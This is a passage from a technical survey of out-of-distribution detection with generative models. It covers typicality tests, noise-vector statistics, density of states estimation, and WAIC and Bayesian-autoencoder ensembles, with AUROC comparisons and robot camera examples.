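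1. A network pretrained on ImageNet converts every familiar training image into a feature vector, and the detector stores these vectors.
2. For a new image, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity s between its feature vector and any stored one.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − s) to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The flow scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood means that the image is unfamiliar.

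An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of about 5 brightness levels, and one with a similarity of 0.80 gets about 20. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992 for SVHN and from 0.635 to 0.983 for CelebA. With a model trained on SVHN, the method's AUROC was at least 0.999 for all three unfamiliar sets, whose images were more complex than the familiar ones.

But similarity alone matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it scored 0.995 for SVHN and 0.989 for CelebA. Kim does not claim that the full method outperforms similarity alone. An engineer who already has the pretrained network and the stored vectors could therefore skip the flow, at least for images like these.

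To test whether the flow helps when similarity is less reliable, Kim replaced the real similarities with random values that were only slightly higher for familiar images. With SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, these values alone had an AUROC of 0.759, and the full method reached 0.816. The flow helped here, but its raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.997 on the same pair before any noise was added.

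## Testing whether an input is typical

Subtracting the compressed length can ruin a detector when unfamiliar images are more complex than familiar ones. A typicality test leaves the likelihood unchanged and flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually low or high. The idea comes from information theory, where an outcome is typical if its log-probability is close to the average. The most probable outcome may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has around 90 heads.

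### Where samples lie in 3,072 dimensions

The entropy H of a density p is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. A sequence of N independent inputs belongs to the typical set if its own average is within a tolerance ε of the entropy:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

If N is large enough, nearly every sequence drawn from p meets this condition, however small the tolerance.

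A single image is a sequence of length one, so this guarantee doesn't cover it directly. But something similar holds if the image consists of many independent values. Suppose it has d = 3,072 values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the origin, the log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

Each squared value averages 1, so r² averages 3,072 and r is close to 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The samples therefore form a thin shell around the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density exceeds that of a typical sample by 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so the log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above their average.

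Samples rarely fall near the dense centre because it has so little volume. Doubling the radius from 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the density by a factor of e^1152, but it increases the volume of a shell of fixed thickness by a factor of 2^3071, or about e^2129.

For this Gaussian and a single input, the condition becomes ½|3,072 − r²| ≤ ε. It excludes the origin, which a lower limit on the likelihood would accept. But it depends only on r, so a vector whose first value is √3,072 ≈ 55.4 and whose other values are all zero passes at any tolerance, because it has exactly the average log-density. Samples from the Gaussian don't look like this, since their largest value is usually around 3.5.

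### A test for batches of inputs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition into a test that works with any density model. It judges a batch of M inputs together. The engineer does the first four steps before deployment:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training examples to estimate the entropy, Ĥ.
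2. Draw 50 batches of M examples from held-out familiar data, with replacement. This is a bootstrap, which reuses one dataset to simulate many.
3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average −log p(x) and Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
5. In use, compute the same difference for each new batch, and flag the batch if the difference exceeds the threshold.

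With 50 draws, the 99th percentile is close to the largest value, so the threshold is a noisy estimate. Nalisnick and colleagues found that more draws made little difference, but extra draws take almost no computation once the likelihoods are available.

Following the definition would mean estimating the entropy from the model's own samples, but this worked worse. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, the share of two-image SVHN batches that the test flagged fell from 78% to 29%. The samples' likelihoods were more spread out than those of real images, which suggests that the model was imperfect.

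Centring the test on the training data makes it more tolerant of unusually high likelihoods than of unusually low ones. The small Glow from the 2018 paper averaged about 0.08 bits per dimension more on held-out images than on training images. Held-out batches are therefore about that far from Ĥ on average, which widens the accepted range on both sides. A batch with unusually high likelihood can then deviate from the held-out average by about 0.16 bits per dimension more than one with unusually low likelihood before the test rejects it. Estimating the entropy from held-out data, as *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* does, avoids this. The benefit may be small. When Bomatter and colleagues made this change for single images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose only from 0.790 to 0.803.

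The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the 2019 test flagged. The false alarm rate stayed between 0% and 5%, and was 1% for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
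| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help only if the average likelihoods differ. PixelCNN gave the letters of NotMNIST almost the same likelihoods as the familiar clothing images, so the test flagged the letters no more often. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar set as a whole was even closer to Ĥ than the held-out faces were, so no threshold could flag the unfamiliar set without also flagging the faces. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images.

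In the PixelCNN case, the model holds useful information that the likelihood leaves out. A test that compares how the log-likelihood changes with each pixel value flagged all NotMNIST batches of ten. It did worse on MNIST, flagging only 27% of batches of that size.

### Judging one observation at a time

A robot usually has to decide from the current frame. The batch results say little about this, because averaging over M independent inputs shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M. To see the effect, suppose the scores of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers follow bell curves with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.35 bits per dimension. The averages differ by 1.075, as in the 2018 measurements. These assumed curves reproduce the raw-likelihood AUROC of 0.06, and with the threshold set for 1% false alarms they give:

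| Batch size | Allowed deviation, bits per dimension | House numbers flagged, calculated | House numbers flagged, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 9% | – |
| 2 | 1.09 | 47% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 100% | 100% |

The calculated AUROC for single images is 0.88, even though the detector misses 91% of house numbers at this threshold. Real photographs vary far more in likelihood than the Gaussian samples did. The Gaussian samples' spread of 39 nats is 0.018 bits per dimension, about a thirtieth of the 0.6 assumed here for photographs.

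Waiting for ten frames may not solve the problem, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and averaging them removes little of the variation. If the engineer sets the threshold by bootstrapping randomly drawn frames, a robot facing a plain but familiar wall could trigger a false alarm, because all ten frames would have unusually high likelihoods. The bootstrap should draw stretches of consecutive frames instead. Averaging also delays the decision and can hide a single bad frame.

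*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) measured how well the test works on single images with Glow. Bomatter and colleagues repeated this with flow-matching models in 2026. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Glow, raw | Glow, typicality | Flow matching, raw | Flow matching, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
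| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

The test corrects the worst reversal and performs only slightly worse than raw likelihood where raw likelihood already works. On short tables of sensor readings, where raw likelihood rarely fails, the test is more likely to hurt than help. It does badly when the likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs cluster near the average for familiar ones. This happens with celebrity faces under the flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, so the faces score as more typical than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

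The single-image test is also biased towards rating images of middling complexity as familiar. When Bomatter and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 as familiar and SVHN as unfamiliar, most of the images with the highest novelty scores were simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. This happened because CIFAR-10 contains both the highest and the lowest likelihoods across the two datasets. A robot that uses this test as a gate might stop in front of a blank wall it has seen many times.

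### Looking inside the noise vector

A flow's noise vectors for familiar images should look like Gaussian samples. The annulus method therefore applies the shell condition to these vectors, flagging an input if its vector is much shorter or longer than √d. Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed the method in 2018, and Nalisnick and colleagues compared it with their own typicality test. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the annulus method flagged 87% of ImageNet batches of two, compared with 64% for the typicality test. But it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches even at M = 25, and with a Glow trained on clothing it never flagged the MNIST digits. The method uses only the latent term of the likelihood, whereas the large difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is in the volume term.

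Length is also a crude description of a vector with thousands of values. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) give an example that no test of length can catch in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They draw two values whose squares sum to 2, then repeat the pair to fill the vector. The resulting vector has exactly the right length despite its obvious pattern.

Their white-noise test looks for such patterns. The detector subtracts an autoregressive model's prediction from each pixel value and divides by the standard deviation of the prediction error. For familiar images, the resulting residuals should be uncorrelated, or white noise. For unfamiliar ones, the model leaves more of the image's structure unexplained. The residuals of a face under a CIFAR-10 model, for instance, still show the shape of the face. The novelty score is the Box–Pierce statistic, which adds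 up the squared correlations between residuals that are l positions apart:

$$Q = d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

With 3,072 values, a distance adds about 1 to Q if residuals that far apart are uncorrelated, and about 31 if their correlation is 0.1. Wang and colleagues include only multiples of 96, which compare each pixel with those directly below it, because other distances mostly add noise.

With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this test gave an AUROC of 0.83 for SVHN and 0.97 for CelebA. Flagging likelihoods far from the median in either direction gave 0.69 and 0.77. A linear version of the test, which needs no neural network, only the covariance matrix of the training images, reached 0.95 for SVHN but 0.67 for CelebA. Wang and colleagues suggest using the linear version as a first check because it takes little compute. They also take its success as a warning about the usual dataset pairs,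 which evidently differ a lot in simple texture.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it was meant to make texture less useful. The white-noise test's AUROC dropped to 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear version. Applying the linear version to what a variational autoencoder failed to reconstruct raised the AUROC to 0.84. However, the test had no consistent advantage on synthetic images with smaller differences in content.

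### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term and a volume term, and it can be typical even when both terms are unusual. Suppose that for familiar images the latent term averages −4,400 nats and the volume term 12,000, each with a standard deviation of 50. An unfamiliar image with terms of −4,700 and 12,300 has the average log-likelihood of 7,600 nats, although each term is six standard deviations from its average.

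Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the failure reported in 2019 was partly due to the test and not a basic limit of density models. Their method, density of states estimation, works as follows for Glow:

1. For every training image, record the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term.
2. Estimate a smooth one-dimensional density q̂ for each of these three statistics by placing a small bell curve at every recorded value.
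3. For a new image, look up how common each of its values is and add the results:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = -\sum_{j}\log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

Here T_j(x) is the value of statistic j for the image. A second version trains a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around familiar combinations of values. Unlike the sum, this version accounts for correlations between the statistics. For variational autoencoders, the method uses five statistics, including how well the decoder reproduces the image and how far the image's code distribution deviates from the fixed one.

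Adding useless statistics does little harm. In a test with clothing and digits, adding 10,000 random statistics lowered the AUROC by about 1%. A model that has memorised its training images is a greater risk, because the statistics then have different values for held-out images than for training images. Morningstar and colleagues had to penalise large network weights in Glow to prevent this.

The first version performed very well with Glow but not with flow matching. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.973 with Glow and 0.802 with flow matching. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it was 0.976 with Glow and 0.432 with flow matching.

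The original CelebA results should be treated with caution. Raw likelihood under Glow already detected CelebA with an AUROC of 0.914, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured 0.53. With CelebA as the familiar set, density of states estimation also separated mirrored faces from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.945. Mirroring a face hardly makes it unfamiliar, so the detector was probably responding to some trace of image processing.

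### Testing the shape of the noise

Bomatter and colleagues test whether the noise vector that a flow-matching model assigns to an image looks like Gaussian noise, instead of using the likelihood. If the vector is Gaussian noise, its 3,072 values are independent draws from the same bell curve, so a single image provides enough data for a statistical test. They check two properties of the vector.

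The **Anderson–Darling statistic** sorts the values in the vector and measures how far their distribution deviates from the bell curve, with extra weight on the tails. The **spectral statistic**, which unlike Anderson–Darling depends on the order of the values, splits the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the average power. The result is about 1 for pure noise and higher if some frequencies dominate, as they do when values are correlated.

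The following vectors all have length 55.4, so they pass the annulus test. The third is an ordinary Gaussian sample with its values sorted from smallest to largest.

| Noise vector | White-noise test | Anderson–Darling | Spectral statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole length in one value | passes | flagged | passes |
| Repeated pair of values | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Sorted Gaussian sample | flagged | passes | flagged |

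To combine the two statistics, the detector converts each into its percentile among held-out familiar images and takes the higher one. It then uses the combined scores of a second set of held-out images to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. Bomatter and colleagues prove a limit on how far the actual rate can exceed the chosen one, but the limit is loose. With 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, it allows an excess of almost 15 percentage points. Guaranteeing an excess below 1 point would take about a million images. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, the actual rate was close to the chosen one.

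The table compares AUROCs for the same flow-matching models.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Typicality | Density of states | Noise-vector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

More relevant to a robot, they also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, including simulated weather:

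| Damage | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise-vector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Changed contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The noise-vector test has the best average, but it detects fog only somewhat better than chance. The network also doesn't turn large areas of constant colour into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so the Anderson–Darling statistic can flag them. This gate could therefore flag the blank wall too, though for a different reason.

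The two statistics take almost no time to compute, but the detector still has to run the flow backwards for every image. For diffusion models, *SCOPED* (2025) also proposes a typicality score for single inputs.

### Typicality by image region

A small object barely affects a score for the whole image. If an unfamiliar object covers 1% of a 32 by 32 image and each of its values takes 3 extra bits to encode, the score rises by only 0.03 bits per dimension, a twentieth of the spread assumed for ordinary photographs.

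Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues (2026), in *LACToS*, therefore test each region of an image separately. They divide it into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An image of 256 by 256 pixels might have 2,600 of them, with about 25 pixels each. The detector adds noise to the image, and a diffusion model trained on familiar images removes it again. Repeating this produces several versions of what a familiar image might look like there. For each superpixel, a histogram of the pixels in these versions gives a density q, and the novelty score is

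$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log q(x_j) - H(q)\right|$$

where x₁ to x_n are the superpixel's actual pixels and H(q) is the entropy of the histogram. The superpixel supplies the batch that a single image lacks. In practice, each pixel's colour is combined with features from a pretrained image network.

The method assumes that the pixels in a superpixel are independent draws from q, which is at best roughly true of neighbouring pixels. It also has to add enough noise to remove the unfamiliar object, but not so much that it destroys the surroundings that indicate what should be there.

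Hong and colleagues compared the method with six detectors developed for industrial defects. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. The method scored 0.432 on artificial tumours in CT scans, compared with 0.316 for the best other detector. It scored 0.118 on unusual facial features such as scars, compared with 0.080, and only 0.057 on scissors in X-rayed luggage, about the same as the runner-up's 0.055. The method rarely flags normal areas but sometimes misses an object completely.

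The method produces a map, so a gate would still need a rule that turns it into one decision. Stopping whenever any region exceeds a threshold could cause constant alarms. With 2,600 regions and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, an ordinary image would average 2.6 flagged regions. Running a diffusion model several times per image is also slow.

### Does typicality explain the reversed ranking?

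Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that house numbers are like the origin of the Gaussian, in that they have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but are almost never sampled from it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation for the real data. They start from a point that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede, which is that if house numbers never occur in the source of CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density and raw likelihood would detect every one. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error.

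They add that if the two sources did overlap, no test could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform the correct one. But a test can still be reliable when sources overlap. The two Gaussians from the discussion of entropy, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, overlap everywhere, and raw likelihood ranks them the wrong way round. But in 3,072 dimensions, the average log-density of the narrower one's samples is 29 standard deviations too high for samples from the wider one, so a typicality test would almost never confuse the two. Typicality can therefore matter even with a perfect model, although this doesn't show that photographs and house numbers are related in the same way.

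Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the Gaussian example, the whole ball of radius 58 also contains nearly all samples. Excluding its interior helps only if unfamiliar inputs happen to fall there. More generally, they prove that every test of a single input does no better than chance against some unfamiliar source. For the typicality test, one such source draws Gaussian samples and sets every value after the first to zero, adjusting the first to keep the sample's length unchanged. The likelihoods still have exactly the same distribution. Adding more statistics to the test catches this source but leaves others undetected.

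The best evidence that a high likelihood for an unfamiliar image need not be an error comes from an earlier experiment in which the true density was approximately known. Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated its samples as the familiar data. They made unfamiliar images by setting half of the autoencoder's code to zero, which moves the code towards the dense centre of its distribution. The autoencoder gave these images higher likelihoods than its ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of the samples also did so, correctly in this case. However, the images were designed to have high likelihoods.

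Wang and colleagues also found that a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 assigns higher density to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.02, so the fault isn't specific to deep networks. This is weaker evidence, since a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs and the fit could have estimation errors of its own. The result also conflicts with the AUROC of 1.0 that Just and Ghosal reported for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. In 3,072 dimensions, such results may depend heavily on how the fit handles directions in which the training images hardly vary.

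The test can work under either explanation, because it only needs the likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs to differ from those of held-out familiar data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods based on typicality may succeed by compensating for estimation error. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes the criticism but points to good benchmark results for a typicality score based on the gradient of the log-likelihood. The explanation matters more for predicting failures. If estimation error is the cause, the likelihoods for the same unfamiliar condition may move to the other side of the familiar range after retraining or a change of model, so an engineer should repeat the checks each time.

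## Using the disagreement of several density models

If retraining a density model changes the likelihoods of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, the size of the change can serve as a novelty score. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) proposed training several density models and penalising inputs whose log-likelihoods vary across the models.

### Mean minus variance

Choi and colleagues trained five models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. If model k gives the input x the log-likelihood log p_k(x), the score is

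$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_k\left[\log p_k(x)\right] - \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log p_k(x)\right]$$

A low WAIC indicates an unfamiliar input, so the novelty score is the WAIC with its sign reversed.

The variance estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a model's parameters. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. They should give similar likelihoods to familiar inputs, because the training data constrain those likelihoods, but they can give different likelihoods to unfamiliar ones. Bayesian statistics describes the plausible settings by a probability distribution called the posterior. The five trained models are a rough substitute for samples from it.

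Watanabe derived the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) in 2010 to estimate how well a model will fit new data, given how well it fits the training data. In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) point out that this theory assumes the new data come from the same source as the training data. It therefore gives no reason to expect WAIC to recognise data from a different source.

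### An example in nats

Suppose five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 each score a photograph and an image of a house number. The mean log-likelihoods below are close to the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, but the standard deviations across models are invented.

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | SVHN house number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood, nats | −7,370 | −5,090 |
| Standard deviation, nats | 10 | 60 |
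| Variance | 100 | 3,600 |
| WAIC | −7,470 | −8,690 |
| WAIC if log-likelihoods are first divided by 3,072 | −2.399 | −1.657 |

The house number has the higher mean log-likelihood, but its variance is large enough to give it the lower WAIC, which is the right order. Dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072, the number of values in the image, reverses the order. This divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072 squared, so the variance penalty almost disappears.

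The unit therefore matters, unlike with raw likelihood. Watanabe's theory requires the log-likelihood of the whole input in nats. Many codebases return bits per dimension, which the engineer should multiply by −D ln 2 before computing the variance.

### Why WAIC should not detect atypical inputs

Choi and colleagues themselves argued that WAIC should fail on house numbers. They fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a single Gaussian, leaving out part of the data each time. WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. The centre therefore got the best score, even though it is a highly atypical point.

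A short calculation shows why the penalty doesn't help. Suppose each model is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in d dimensions and estimates only its mean, from n examples of its own. At distance r from the true centre, the variance across models is

$$\operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log p_k(x)\right] = \frac{r^2}{n} + \frac{d}{2n^2}$$

The models agree most at the centre, where the density is also highest, so both parts of WAIC favour the centre. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the variance across models is only about 0.06 for a typical sample, while the log-likelihood at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample.

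More training data would shrink the variance further without changing the 1,536 nats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* similarly argues that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar data grows.

### Conflicting results

The first experiments contradicted the argument. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 for SVHN with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.075 for a single model. For CelebA, the AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.997. WAIC also detected images altered to get a high likelihood from a density model. For models trained on clothing, the AUROC on these images rose from 0.001 to 1.000.

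To explain the results, Choi and colleagues looked at the length of the noise vectors. The average length varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10. They suggest that the likelihoods of very different images are sensitive to a model's starting weights and architecture.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result. They also trained five Glow models, but their WAIC values for SVHN overlapped with those for CIFAR-10 or were higher. Choi and colleagues had used a different optimiser and stopped training early based on held-out data, but neither choice mattered. Other differences remain, such as the number of training steps (200,000 in the original and 100,000 in the replication), so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

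Later tests of WAIC mostly agree with the failed replication. The table gives AUROCs. Where a paper states the ensemble size, it is five models.

| Test | Model | Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Raw likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.146 |
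| Choi and colleagues | Autoencoder | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | Autoencoder | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | Autoencoder | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 |

WAIC usually improves a badly reversed ranking, but not enough to correct it, and it can make a mediocre ranking worse. Across all their dataset pairs, Morningstar and colleagues found an average rank of 3.06 for WAIC and 2.2 for raw likelihood, where 1 is best. WAIC also made almost no difference on two more practical problems. Its AUROC on the bacterial genomes was 0.628, compared with 0.626 for raw likelihood. On fraudulent credit card transactions, Choi and colleagues measured 0.947 for WAIC and 0.946 for a single model.

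Averaging the models' likelihoods doesn't help either. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with five Glow models and found almost the same gap in favour of SVHN. The logarithm of an average of five likelihoods is at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, below the highest of the five log-likelihoods. Averaging therefore can't remove a gap of more than 2,000 nats that all five models share.

### Too little disagreement, or too much luck

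The models in an ensemble may be too similar to disagree much. Choi and colleagues used the same architecture and training set for all their models, varying only the starting weights and the randomness of training. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that even Glow networks trained on different datasets rank images almost identically, so new starting weights may make little difference.

In the worked example, the house number gets the lower WAIC only if the variance of its log-likelihood across the ensemble exceeds 2,380, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 49 nats, or 0.023 bits per dimension. Small differences between training setups could easily put an ensemble on either side of this limit.

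Chance could also do this, because five models give a poor estimate of a variance. The table shows how often an ensemble of five would give a house number the lower WAIC if the house number's log-likelihood were normally distributed across training runs and everything else were as in the example.

| True standard deviation between runs | Ensembles with the right order |
|---|---|
| 40 nats | 20% |
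| 60 nats | 62% |
| 100 nats | 92% |

A training run that gives one house number an unusually high likelihood probably does the same for most others. An ensemble would then tend to rank nearly all house numbers correctly or nearly all of them wrongly, which might explain why the published AUROCs for SVHN are so extreme. The results of Ren and colleagues also suggest that the AUROC depends partly on chance. They formed several ensembles from 30 trained models, and the standard error of the AUROC for SVHN was 0.089 for WAIC and 0.003 for raw likelihood.

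Training more models makes the estimate steadier but does not make the models disagree more. With 20 models, the 62% in the table would rise to about 86%, but the 20% would fall to about 8%.

Mixing architectures increases disagreement, but not necessarily on novel inputs. Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ averaged 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on SVHN. It therefore differs from the small Glow by about 560 nats on an average CIFAR-10 image and 510 on an average SVHN image. An ensemble of the two would penalise the CIFAR-10 image about 22% more than the SVHN image.

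Subtracting each model's average on held-out familiar images would remove this effect. But the models would then differ by only about 53 nats on the average house-number image. The resulting variance of about 1,400 is too small to offset that image's advantage of about 2,260 nats in mean log-likelihood.

It is safer to record the mean and standard deviation separately for each test set before combining the two. If the standard deviation is no higher for fog or a covered lens than for familiar frames, the disagreement will not be useful, however the two are weighted. Repeating the comparison with a second, separately trained ensemble would show whether a good result was luck.

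### Bayesian variational autoencoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato obtain many models from one training run. They train a variational autoencoder with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds noise to the training steps so that the decoder's weights keep moving among settings that fit the data. After each pass through the training set, they save a copy of the decoder. A second version of the method samples the encoder's weights in the same way.

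Their score drops the mean likelihood and measures only disagreement. For M models, it is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x)}$$

If all the models were equally plausible beforehand, w_k is the probability that model k is the right one after seeing x. D is M if all the models assign the input the same likelihood, and approaches 1 if one model assigns it a far higher likelihood than the others do. A low D means that this one input would strongly change how plausible each model is, so the input probably differs from the training data. The novelty score is −D.

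Adding the same amount to every model's log-likelihood leaves D unchanged, so an image cannot look familiar just because it is easy for all the models to predict. But D quickly falls towards its minimum of 1 as the log-likelihoods move apart. With five models, D is 5 if the log-likelihoods are equal, 1.42 if one is 3 nats above the other four, and almost exactly 1 if the difference is 10 nats. D could hardly separate the two images in the worked example, because the models' log-likelihoods differ by many nats on both.

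With the second version, the AUROC was 0.921 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.814 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.557 and 0.574 for raw likelihood. In a harder test, the researchers trained on eight of the ten clothing classes and treated the other two as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.683 with the second version and 0.693 with the simpler one. They did not report results for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

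*Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) tested that pair and compared three ways of sampling decoders, drawing 200 decoders with each. It also added two scores, the entropy of the weights w_k and the plain standard deviation of the log-likelihoods. The table gives AUROCs for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and for SWAG, which takes less computation and fits a Gaussian to the parameter values the network passes through during training.

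| Score | Monte Carlo, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Monte Carlo, FashionMNIST / MNIST | SWAG, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SWAG, FashionMNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.604 | 0.404 | 0.603 | 0.251 |
| WAIC | 0.624 | 0.558 | 0.643 | 0.199 |
| D | 0.804 | 0.953 | 0.733 | 0.800 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.846 | 0.973 | 0.765 | 0.825 |
| Standard deviation | 0.925 | 0.996 | 0.713 | 0.199 |

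With Monte Carlo sampling, the standard deviation works far better than WAIC. Glazunov and Zarras explain that likelihoods vary so much from image to image that the mean outweighs the disagreement between models. This fits most of their results, but probably not SWAG on FashionMNIST, where WAIC and the standard deviation have the same AUROC to four digits. That suggests the variance determined the ranking. The models disagreed less about the digits than about the clothing they had trained on. Disagreement can therefore also be lower for simple images, much as it is smallest at the centre of the Gaussian.

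The entropy never fell below 0.76 across the four dataset pairs and three sampling methods, so it seems the safest choice when sampling quality is uncertain. These results all come from small autoencoders whose average likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was already better than chance, so they don't show that disagreement would correct the much stronger reversal in Glow.

Better sampling methods take longer to train. SWAG adds almost nothing to the training time of an ordinary autoencoder, while the slowest method takes up to five times as long. That method, Bayes by Backpropagation, learns a mean and a spread for every weight, and its AUROCs were close to those of Monte Carlo sampling. With any of the training methods, the detector must run all 200 decoders on every input.

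### Diffusion and flow-matching ensembles

Training and scoring with an ensemble of five large generative models takes five times as much computation as with one, so accurate likelihoods could take 500 to 5,000 network evaluations per camera frame. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) rejects ensembles of large diffusion models because they require too much computation. It instead uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce varying predictions.

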